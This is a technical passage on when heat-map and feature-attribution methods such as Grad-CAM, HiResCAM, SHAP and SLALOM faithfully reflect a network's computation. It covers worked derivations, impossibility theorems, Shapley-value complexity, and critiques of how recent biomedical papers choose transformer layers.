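The same heat map formula can be exact on one architecture and wrong on another, so readers need to know where in a network a heat map comes from. If the network's final layers are simple enough, a few lines of algebra can show whether the formula is exact or wrong, without any experiment.

### Average pooling and one linear layer

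The CAM derivation above assumed a network that adds up the values in each of its last feature maps. Many current networks take the average instead. Write $A_p^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, $Z$ for the number of positions, $w_k$ for the map's weight for the class, and $b$ for the bias, a constant that does not depend on the image. The class score is then

$$y=b+\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A_p^k\Big)=b+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p M(p),\qquad M(p)=\sum_k w_k A_p^k.$$

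$M$ is the class activation map. Its values average to the class score minus the bias, so each position $p$ contributes exactly $M(p)/Z$ to the score, where $Z$ is the number of positions.

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the derivative of $y$ with respect to $A_p^k$, averaged over positions. On this network the derivative is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so the average is also $w_k/Z$. Before the final ReLU, the Grad-CAM heat map is therefore $M(p)/Z$, the CAM map divided by a constant, and its values sum to $y-b$. The constant disappears when the software rescales the map to fit its colour range. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give this derivation and name ResNets and DenseNets, two widely used families, as networks of this form.

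Even when the proof holds, the final ReLU makes a region that lowered the score look the same in the heat map as a region that had no effect. The proof also covers only the last step of the computation. It divides the score among the cells of the last feature map, but each cell depends on a window of the image that, in a deep network, can be as large as the whole image. Laying the enlarged map over the scan assumes that each cell mostly reflects the part of the image beneath it. That assumption is usually reasonable for a convolutional network, but the proof does not cover it.

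### One fully connected layer without pooling

Some convolutional networks skip the pooling. They flatten the last feature maps into one long list of numbers and apply a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each channel at each position:

$$y=b+\sum_p\sum_k w_{k,p}\,A_p^k.$$

Giving each position its own weight can make sense for chest scans, where the organs are always in roughly the same place and the same bright patch can mean one thing in the lung and another in the heart. But the gradient at position $p$ is then $w_{k,p}$, and Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, which removes the differences between them.

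If one channel has activations 2 and 4 at two positions, with weights 3 and −1 and no bias, the class score is $3\cdot 2-1\cdot 4=2$. The first position raises the score by 6 and the second lowers it by 4. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 3 and −1, to get 1, then multiplies both activations by this average, which gives a map of 2 and 4. The map is brightest at the second position, even though that position lowered the score. ReLU doesn't change the map, because both values are positive.

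Suppose a network with average pooling has the same two activations and a weight of 2. The average activation is 3, the score is 6, and the gradient is 1 at each position. Grad-CAM again gives 2 and 4. This time the map is exactly right, but it is identical to the incorrect one, so nobody could tell which is correct by looking at them.

In general, Grad-CAM's error at position $p$ of the flattened network is

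$$\sum_k\big(\bar{w}_k-w_{k,p}\big)A_p^k,$$

where $\bar{w}_k$ is the average weight for channel $k$. The error is zero everywhere if each channel has the same weight at all positions, which is what average pooling enforces.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

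$$H(p)=\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_p^k}\,A_p^k.$$

For the flattened network, the gradient is $w_{k,p}$, so $H(p)=\sum_k w_{k,p}A_p^k$. The fully connected layer adds up these same terms to get the score, which completes the proof. In the example, HiResCAM gives 6 and −4, which sum to 2. On a network with average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM, so it extends CAM's exactness to a larger class of networks.

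### How much the averaging matters in practice

Draelos and Carin measured the error as the distance between each heat map and the true contributions of the positions, using photographs of 20 kinds of object. They tested variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which follows from the proof. Across both networks, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, with both extremes on the ResNet variant.

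Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on 250 image-class pairs, without telling them which was which. In 18 of the 20 object classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map 80 per cent of the time and HiResCAM's 13 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better, on average, with outlines of the objects. Someone who chose between the methods by eye would therefore tend to choose Grad-CAM, whose maps misrepresent the computation. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct. For example, if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks rather than the train.

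The error can also make a sound network look unreliable. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT examples in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have reason to distrust the predictions. Two chosen examples don't show how often this happens.

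### Where the guarantee ends

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only when a single fully connected layer follows the feature map. Suppose instead that a network adds two activations, subtracts 5 and applies ReLU. With activations of 2 and 4, the score is 1. The gradient is 1 at both positions, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both give 2 and 4, which sum to 6 instead of 1. Both maps also make the second position look twice as important as the first, even though the two are equally necessary, since setting either activation to zero would reduce the score to 0.

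The guarantee does not cover the original VGG16, which ends in three fully connected layers, or any network when the user takes the map from an earlier convolutional layer. Both methods still run in these cases and may give useful maps, but no proof shows that the maps match the computation. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with average pooling or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer. A developer who has not yet chosen an architecture can easily follow this advice, since standard ResNets and DenseNets already qualify.

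Draelos and Carin write that proof is the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of model. That seems too strong, because an experiment can expose an unfaithful map, and repeated tests can give some confidence where no proof exists. A proof, however, covers every image, including those nobody thought to test.

### Why the last layer of a vision transformer can give a blank map

The blank map mentioned earlier arises because the classifier of a standard vision transformer reads only the class token. Let $x_0^{(L)}$ be the class token at the output of the last block and $x_1^{(L)},\dots,x_N^{(L)}$ the patch tokens. The score is some function $y=f\big(x_0^{(L)}\big)$, so

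$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i^{(L)}}=0\qquad\text{for every patch } i=1,\dots,N.$$

Grad-CAM's weights are then all zero, and so is the map, however complicated $f$ is. A final layer normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers in each token) does not change this result, because the step treats each token separately.

The patches had their effect earlier, through attention. Leaving out the normalisation and the division into several attention heads, the attention step of the last block turns the class token into

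$$z_0=x_0+\sum_j a_{0j}\,V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is a token entering the block, $a_{0j}$ is the attention weight that the class token gives it, and the matrix $V$ converts the token into what it passes on. Changing a patch token $x_j$ changes what it passes on, and also changes the attention weights. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}=a_{0j}V^{\top}g+(\text{the effect through the attention weights}),\qquad g=\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_0},$$

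which is not zero in general. After this attention step, the rest of the block processes each token separately, so nothing in a patch token can reach the class token any more. A map based on patch-token gradients must therefore use tokens from before the last attention step.

The map can still be wrong when the gradient isn't zero. Suppose that two patch tokens hold the single numbers 2 and 4, the class token gives them attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is the weighted sum. The first patch contributes 1.5 and the second contributes 1. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradients are 0.75 and 0.25. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and gives a map of 1 and 2, which ranks the patches in the wrong order. The attention weights cause the same problem as the position-specific weights of the flattened network. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, which would give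 the correct 1.5 and 1 here. But its guarantee doesn't hold for a real transformer, where the attention weights themselves depend on the tokens and more layers follow.

Some vision transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens instead. If one linear layer follows the average, the network has the form that makes CAM exact, and Grad-CAM computed on the tokens that enter the average divides the score among them without error. The last layer is therefore the best-founded place to take patch-token gradients in these models, but it is useless for that purpose in models that classify from a class token. Readers need to know how a model pools its tokens to judge the choice of layer.

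### The choices a user has to make

The table below shows the six tensors (arrays of numbers) in each block that Wall and colleagues list as possible substitutes for the convolutional feature map. The right-hand column gives the results of the derivation above for the last block of a model whose classifier uses only the class token.

| Candidate | What it contains | Gradient in the last block |
|---|---|---|
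| Output of the first normalisation | Tokens about to enter attention | Generally non-zero for patch tokens |
| Attention matrix | Weights between pairs of tokens | Non-zero only in the class token's row |
| Output of each attention head | What each token collected | Zero for patch tokens |
| Output of the second normalisation | Tokens after attention | Zero for patch tokens |
| Output of the feedforward network | Each token after further processing on its own | Zero for patch tokens |
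| Output of the block | The sum of the earlier tokens and that result | Zero for patch tokens |

After picking a tensor, the user must choose the weights. Averaging the patch tokens' gradients is closest to the original formula. Using the class token's gradient avoids the blank map even at the output of the last block, but there the patch tokens get weights that the network applied only to the class token. A map made this way can look convincing even though the network never performs the calculation it describes. Cheng (2025) points out that in the last layer, every token except the class token goes untrained, because the classifier doesn't use the others. The layer's weights do get trained, but only for their effect on the class token.

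If the tensor has several attention heads, the user also has to decide whether to add the heads before or after ReLU. Adding them before lets negative evidence in one head cancel positive evidence in another, which can't happen afterwards because ReLU has already discarded the negative evidence.

Finally, the user removes the class token and arranges the patch scores in a grid. Some models have another token to remove, such as DeiT's distillation token, which helps the model learn from a second network during training. Wall and colleagues stress that the reshaping is only for display and does not show that the transformer represents the image as a grid.

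The grid is also less trustworthy than it looks, because attention mixes the patches, so an exact division of the score among tokens need not be exact among patches. If one patch starts at 0 and another at 10, and each token keeps 60 per cent of its own value and takes 40 per cent of the other's, the tokens become 4 and 6. The model then averages them to get a score of 5, and Grad-CAM credits them with 2 and 3. That is correct for the tokens, but it gives the first patch 40 per cent of the credit although it contributed nothing. After a second round of the same mixing, its share is 48 per cent. Real transformers mix less evenly than this, because attention weights vary and every block carries the old tokens forward alongside the new information.

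In earlier layers, each token is more closely tied to its image patch, but more unexplained computation lies between the map and the score. Wall and colleagues found that middle layers often gave more plausible maps of their example picture than the last layer did. That is a reason to look at several layers, but we can't tell which map is faithful from how plausible it looks.

### Which layer recent biomedical papers chose

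Most of the papers in Wall and colleagues' audit cited only methods made for convolutional networks, but some recent authors explain their choice. Qasrawi, AbuGhoush and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules*, trained a small vision transformer on CT scans from 264 patients. They state that the last block's patch tokens receive no gradient because the classifier takes the class token as input. They take the map from the output of the previous block instead, using the average patch gradient as the weights. This agrees with the derivation.

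Their map has a different complication. The program takes three slices through the chest, one horizontal and two vertical, and stacks them as the red, green and blue channels of one picture, so each patch token combines three views of different anatomy. Qasrawi and colleagues overlay the map on the horizontal slice, but a bright cell could equally reflect what was at that position in one of the other two. They present the maps as exploratory and not as a validated way of locating nodules, which seems right.

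Presacan, Hernández Mesa and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI to unveil cellular autophagy dynamics*, reached a similar solution in cell biology. They classified microscope images of cells by how actively the cells were recycling their own contents. They explain that they used the output of the first normalisation in the last block because the decision rests on the class token and the last layer lacks gradients. This output comes just before the final attention step, the last point at which patch tokens can still affect the decision. They then dropped the class token and arranged the remaining 49 tokens in a 7 by 7 grid. Biologists agreed with the resulting maps, which suggests that the maps are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model's computation.

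In other papers, whether the choice is sound depends on how the model pools its tokens. *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images and patient metadata* (Sonuç, Saihood and colleagues, 2026) takes the patch tokens from the output of the last encoder layer. Its transformer condenses each image into 768 numbers, which could be either a class token or an average of the patch tokens. The described procedure would be reasonable with an average but would give a blank map with a class token. The paper's maps are not blank, so some gradient evidently reached the tensor used. *Explainable ViT-XGB*, which grades diabetic eye disease, raises the same question. It averages gradients over the 196 patch positions of the "final transformer block", which could also mean a point inside the block, before its attention step.

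For the skin lesion system, two other design decisions probably matter more than the layer. Sonuç and colleagues shrink each photograph to 48 by 48 pixels to save computing time, leaving a 3 by 3 grid of patches. In a photograph centred on a lesion, the middle cell will often contain the lesion no matter which of its features the network used, so a bright centre is weak evidence of sound reasoning. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the map would have had 196 cells and accuracy would have risen from 95.02 to 95.78 per cent, but training would have taken 6.5 hours instead of 45 minutes. The maps also explain only the transformer, as Sonuç and colleagues make clear. The final diagnosis comes from two other classifiers, whose combined accuracy is 98.55 per cent. Given the gap in accuracy, the transformer and the full system must disagree on at least 3.5 per cent of the test images. For those images,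 the heat map explains a diagnosis that the system did not give.

*An Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Lung Cancer Classification* instead takes gradients with respect to the attention maps of the final self-attention block, separately for each of five CT slices. If the classifier reads a class token, that token's row of the attention matrix has a gradient, so the zero-gradient problem need not arise. But the map weights connections between tokens rather than the tokens' contents, so a doctor shouldn't expect it to match a map made by Qasrawi and colleagues' procedure, even for the same model and scan.

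*Systematic Evaluation of Vision Transformers for Automated Cervical Cancer Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) gives the hardest description to interpret. Its model classifies images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, using a linear layer on the class token. Albzour and Lam report taking the gradient of the score with respect to the patch tokens "output by the final transformer encoder block". Taken literally, that gradient is zero and the map is blank, because the score depends only on the class token at that point.

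Their maps were not blank. Albzour and Lam report a focus score, the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside a hand-drawn region. In their examples of correctly classified abnormal cells, 98 to 100 per cent of the brightness fell on abnormal regions or nuclei, compared with 14 to 43 per cent in the abnormal cells that the model missed. A blank map has no brightness to divide, so the program must have computed something other than what that sentence describes. Elsewhere they refer to "final attention-layer feature representations", which could mean tokens from before the last attention step. That would be a sound choice. They also write that they averaged the gradients "across channels", whereas Grad-CAM averages them across positions. This may be a wording mistake or a different method.

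If the maps came from a suitable layer, the focus scores would suggest that the model missed abnormal cells when it relied on normal-looking regions. One could check the code to see which tensor the program used, then print the gradient at that tensor for a single image to see whether it is zero.

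## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Each proof about class activation maps concerns one formula applied at one point in a network. Other researchers have proved broader theorems that rule out whole families of explanation. Such a theorem supports the claim that a particular architecture resists explanation only if it does not apply to other architectures.

### Transformers and additive models

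The most direct claim of this sort comes from Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that transformers cannot represent additive models. An additive model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight and adds the weights up:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $w_i(t_i)$ is its weight there and $b$ is a constant. People tend to read feature attributions this way. If one word has a score of 0.3 and another 0.2, we expect the output to fall by 0.5 when we delete both. LIME fits such a model explicitly.

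The proof feeds a transformer the same word $k$ times. All the tokens are then identical, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$. If each token passes on the vector $v$, the attention step produces

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v,$$

whatever $k$ is. The rest of the network receives the same numbers each time, so it gives the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect". An additive model in which "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 must give 1.5 for one copy and 4.5 for three (with $b=0$). Adding layers doesn't help, because identical tokens leave each layer still identical. The only additive models that escape the proof are those whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

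Leemann and colleagues checked this on artificial reviews made from ten words with fixed weights. They set the log odds of a positive label (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a negative label) to the sum of the words' weights. They then tested the trained models on sequences of different lengths that repeated the word "perfect". Fully connected networks reproduced the sum fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output at every length, however many layers they had. SHAP should have given each copy of the word a score of 1.5. Its scores were roughly correct for a fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high on short sequences and too low on long ones.

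The test is somewhat harsh. Reviews that consist of one repeated word were very rare in training, and ten copies of "perfect" mean a probability of over 99.9999 per cent, so a model could hardly learn the exact log odds from the training labels. But the fully connected networks faced the same difficulty and did much better, so the architectures seem to differ. The difference matters most when scientists use explanations to learn about their data. If the true relationship is a sum, a fully connected network can learn it and SHAP can recover it. But a transformer may never learn it, and then no explanation of the transformer will reveal it.

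### A surrogate that averages

Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and takes a weighted average as attention does:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i(t)\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i(t)=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance determines how much weight it takes from the other tokens. For example, if two tokens have values of 2 and −1 and attention weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the output is $0.5-0.75=-0.25$. Adding the values would give 1, which has the wrong sign.

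If a model really has this form, a few queries are enough to recover the scores. In the example, the first word alone gives 2, the second alone gives −1, and the pair gives −0.25. The first word's weight must then be

$$\frac{-0.25-(-1)}{2-(-1)}=0.25.$$

The exact procedure takes $2N-1$ queries for a vocabulary of $N$ words, one for each word and $N-1$ for pairs. It is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to a larger sample. One version uses random two-word sequences. The other, which they designed for accuracy, uses the actual text with a few words removed.

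The researchers tested SLALOM on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, using film and restaurant reviews. In one test they removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method, relevance propagation.

SLALOM had no such advantage in a test that changes words in order of their scores and records how the output responds, which uses only the order of the scores. (The test is labeled deletion in the results table but described in the text as adding words.) SHAP and a one-score version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032, where lower is better, compared with 0.041 for relevance propagation and 0.094 for LIME. SHAP took 11.6 seconds per explanation and SLALOM took 3.8. So SHAP is slower but about as good for finding which words mattered most, while SLALOM is better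 for predicting what the model would output without them.

The one-score version also has a flaw. Leemann and colleagues derive the effect of slightly fading a token as $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$, then drop $F$ because it is the same for every token. Because $F$ is subtracted, dropping it changes the relative sizes of the scores and sometimes their signs. Suppose two equally important words have values of 3 and 1, so that the output $F$ is 2. Removing the second word raises the output to 3, but its score is positive, as if the word had raised the output. A corrected formula might have ranked the words better or worse than SHAP.

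Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to Mamba, which contains no attention. They tested how well the scores identified words people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The importance scores reached 0.81 for BERT but only 0.44 for Mamba, whose value scores reached 0.62. This tests plausibility, but the drop would be expected from a surrogate built around attention.

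### Does the theorem cover image models?

The proof requires sequences of different lengths, but a vision transformer normally takes a fixed number of patches. When the number is fixed at $n$, the average is the sum divided by $n$, and a later layer can multiply it by $n$ to recover the sum. If three patches should contribute 2, −1 and 4, equal attention weights give an average of 5/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct sum of 5. So a transformer with a fixed number of patches can represent an additive model, and the theorem does not apply to it. Hiding a patch by painting it grey leaves the number of patches unchanged, so the theorem still does not apply.

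Even for text, the proof leaves out two parts of most real models, one of which is the class token. If a class token comes before $k$ copies of a word and all the attention weights are equal, the class token gets weight $1/(k+1)$, from which the network could compute $k$. The proof rules this out by assuming that every token is identical.

The other is the positional embedding, which marks each token's position. Leemann and colleagues concede that these embeddings could in theory let a transformer distinguish sequences of different lengths. They argue that a network of realistic size couldn't undo the averaging, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. That doesn't seem to follow, since a network that can compute the length need not memorise each sequence, and multiplying the average by the length gives the sum. Their experiments are better evidence because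 they used unmodified models with positional embeddings, but they cover only text.

Nor does the theorem show that additive scores are far off in ordinary use. Take a model that averages the values of $n$ equally important words. If we remove $m$ of them, the output changes by

$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{removed}}(F-v_i).$$

Scores based on removing one word at a time would predict the same sum divided by $n-1$. If 10 of 100 words are removed, the prediction is about 9 per cent too small. If 50 are removed, it is about half the true change. Additive explanations can therefore come close for small changes to a long text, although Leemann and colleagues write that such explanations "cannot possess high fidelity" for transformers.

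### A theorem that covers nearly all networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a result about explanation methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

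Suppose someone wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and can see only the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with a sensitivity and a specificity, like a medical test, except that both figures refer to the worst case over all the models in question. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each. Someone who always gives the same answer gets 1 for one and 0 for the other. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

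$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

so the scores give no better guarantee than guessing.

A pair of one-feature models shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and let both models output 1 at both points. Halfway between them, Model A falls to 0 and Model B rises to 2, before each returns to 1. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1)-f(0)=0$ for both models, even though at the input A is rising with a slope of 2 and B is falling with a slope of −2. The same construction works with many features, because we can choose models that depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces that feature's score to the one-feature case.

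The theorem assumes that the baseline lies partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the family of models is rich enough to include bends like these. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, and other practical neural networks should too, but the theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they can't bend. The theorem therefore gives no reason to call one neural architecture harder to explain than another.

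The theorem does not apply to some methods because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one of these, the plain gradient, reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. LIME and, in general, Grad-CAM also fall outside the theorem, but that is not evidence that they do better than the methods it covers.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks behave better than the counterexamples. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used the scores to predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the image data every method was close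 to guessing.

The image results may have little relevance to medical heat maps, because the questions concerned single pixels and small changes in their brightness. A radiologist usually wants to know whether a whole region mattered, and a method that fails on single pixels could still show that.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a medical example of the inference they warn against. A study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not strictly cover rules that a trial either applies or drops, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, but the inference is still unsafe. If a rule raises the result by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added after another rule, its Shapley value is 0 even though it changes the result in both cases.

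Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then query the model. For example, to find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output, an engineer can vary the watermark at random and see whether the output moves. For one feature and $n$ queries, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a test has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

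where $\delta$ is the range over which the feature varies, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output worth detecting, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten pixels take roughly 20,000. For a deep network, a useful value of $L$ may also be hard to find. But the test needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture.

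### Features that act together

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved a limit that comes from what a model computes. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all of its $d$ features are present and 0 otherwise, as when a diagnosis requires several signs together. Removing any one feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing several. To predict every removal correctly, each score would have to be 1, and the scores would also have to sum to 1. With two features scored $a$ and $b$, the errors over the three possible removals satisfy

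$$|1-a|+|1-b|+|1-a-b|\ge 1.$$

Weiqiu You and colleagues compute such lower bounds for 2 to 20 features and conjecture that the total error grows exponentially. In their calculations, it reaches about 185,000 for 20 features, mostly because there are more removals to add up. Twenty features allow about a million removals, so the average error is about 0.18, compared with 0.33 for two features.

The average can also hide large errors. To reach 0.18, each of the 20 features needs a score of about 0.1. That score predicts a drop of 0.1 from removing one feature, but the true drop is 1. The opposite test, which adds features to an empty input, can be even more misleading. If every feature has a score of zero, the only error comes when all the features are present, so the total error is 1. Scores that explain nothing would therefore do very well on this test.

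Scores for groups of features avoid the problem. You et al. prove that if the target function is a polynomial with $m$ terms, $m$ or fewer groups are enough to predict every insertion and deletion without error. The earlier two-region model, which scored 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 3 with both, needs two groups. A gets a score of 1, and the pair of A and B gets a score of 2 that counts only when both are visible. These scores reproduce every output exactly, which no pair of single-region scores could do. Finding the right groups is difficult, since 196 patches already form 19,110 pairs.

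The limit applies to any network that has learned such a combination, whether convolutional or transformer. If a vendor says a network's architecture makes per-pixel scores misleading, a useful question is whether a different architecture trained on the same task would have learned the same combination.

### Feature visualisation

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that activates some unit of a network as strongly as possible. It describes the unit's general behaviour rather than a single prediction. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* how well someone could predict a unit's response to new images if they had the images that activate it most and least and knew its activation on each.

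Always guessing that a unit's activation is midway between its highest and lowest values gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting activations from a unit's visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any rule, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is off by at least half the range on some input. For example, two units might both respond most to the same striped picture and least to the same black picture, while one responds strongly to almost every image and the other to almost none.

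Very few functions are exempt from this result. The guarantee is available for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single variable, but knowing that a function is convex or always increases is not enough. The result covers every practical image network, so it can't distinguish between architectures either.

Geirhos and colleagues also built manipulated networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process natural images. They compared the activations caused by a class's visualisation with those caused by photographs in an unmanipulated network, Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation resembled photographs of its own class only about as much as photographs of different classes resembled one another, but the similarity rose in the last third. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim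 about it.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

Architecture does affect how long an explanation takes to compute. The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. A lung tumour with 25 slices has about 34 million subsets, and an image with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$.

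For some models, the Shapley value can be computed without averaging over orders. In a linear model, revealing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i-z_i)$ whatever the order, where $z_i$ is the value that replaces feature $i$ when it is hidden. This change is therefore the feature's Shapley value.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues worked out which other models have shortcuts in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). The answer depends partly on how the method fills in hidden features. Baseline SHAP uses one fixed reference input. Interventional SHAP averages over random values drawn without regard to the visible features, while conditional SHAP draws only values that fit them. In the table below, "polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, and "hard" means that most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time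 algorithm exists.

| Model | Baseline and interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP with dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that predict a number | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units, and recurrent networks with ReLU units | Hard | Hard |

The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because Shapley values are additive. If the output is a sum of trees, we can compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add them. A classifier that reports only which class won the vote applies a threshold to the sum, so this shortcut doesn't work.

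The results do not cover convolutional networks or transformers separately, so they give no basis for ranking the two. But *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that structure matters within one class, binarised networks, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1. Exact SHAP values for these networks remain hard to compute even when the number of layers is fixed, but can be computed in polynomial time when the width is fixed.

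A rough example shows why width could matter. Suppose the first layer has three units and 100 binary inputs. An algorithm can read the inputs one at a time and keep a running count for each unit. The counts can take at most $101^3$ combinations, or about a million, whereas the inputs have $2^{100}$. Each extra unit multiplies the number of count combinations by 101. Medical image networks are hundreds of units wide and rarely binarised, so this shortcut currently helps little with them.

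For those networks, people estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders. If the output is a probability, each gain lies between −1 and 1, so 10,000 sampled orders give a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. That error is small enough for a feature with a score of 0.3, but it may be too large for an image of 196 patches, where the average score can be no more than about 0.005. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on the exact values. Bounds of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, would prove that a feature's score is positive.

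Graph networks may allow exact results in some cases. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses networks in which each layer passes information only between neighbours. After two layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes within two links of it, so an algorithm could ignore many subsets of distant nodes. This saving would disappear if every node were linked to every other, as in one of the two descriptions of the lung cancer model.

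Another approach is to design the network so that its attributions can be computed exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) replaces a graph network's usual nonlinear functions with polynomials such as $z+\theta z^2$. Aumann-Shapley attribution, the method behind Integrated Gradients, averages gradients along the straight path from a baseline to the input. If the whole network is a polynomial, the gradient along that path is also a polynomial, so a finite number of evaluations gives its average exactly.

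An exact score can still mislead someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a change in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the polynomials $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, any complete and linear method gives a score whose sign disagrees with the slope at the input in more than a quarter of cases. Aumann-Shapley attribution is complete and linear, so computing it exactly does not remove these errors.

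## Explanation methods rebuilt for transformers and state space models

Much of the trouble with explaining transformers and Mamba models comes from missing rules, which researchers can write, rather than from theorems, which they can't program around. If a new method works where none worked before, the earlier incompatibility was not permanent. How much this proves depends on what the method achieves. It is easy to produce an explanation map, harder to produce scores that add up to the model's output, and harder still to rank the parts of an input so that removing the top-ranked ones changes the output most. Of these, only the ranking result is direct evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

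### Relevance in a linear layer

Bach and colleagues introduced relevance propagation for image classifiers in 2015. The proportional rule described earlier works as follows in a linear layer with two inputs, 2 and 3. Unit A computes $1\cdot 2+2\cdot 3=8$, and unit B computes $3\cdot 2-1\cdot 3=3$. If A has a relevance of 4 and B has 6, the inputs receive

$$R_1=4\cdot\frac{2}{8}+6\cdot\frac{6}{3}=13,\qquad R_2=4\cdot\frac{6}{8}+6\cdot\frac{-3}{3}=-3.$$

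The shares add up to 10, the same as the relevance that entered, so this layer satisfies conservation.

The first input now has more relevance than both output units together. B's contributions of 6 and −3 partly cancel, and dividing by their small sum magnifies them. In a deep network this can happen repeatedly, which fills the map with noise. A variant called the γ-rule reduces this effect by giving extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0.25, B's positive contribution becomes 7.5 and the total becomes 4.5. Instead of 12 and −6, B then passes back 10 and −4, which still add up to 6.

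### Operations that need their own rules

The simplest way to extend this to other layers is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that value. In a linear layer without a constant term, it gives exactly the proportional shares. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) used it to find the parts of a transformer where conservation fails.

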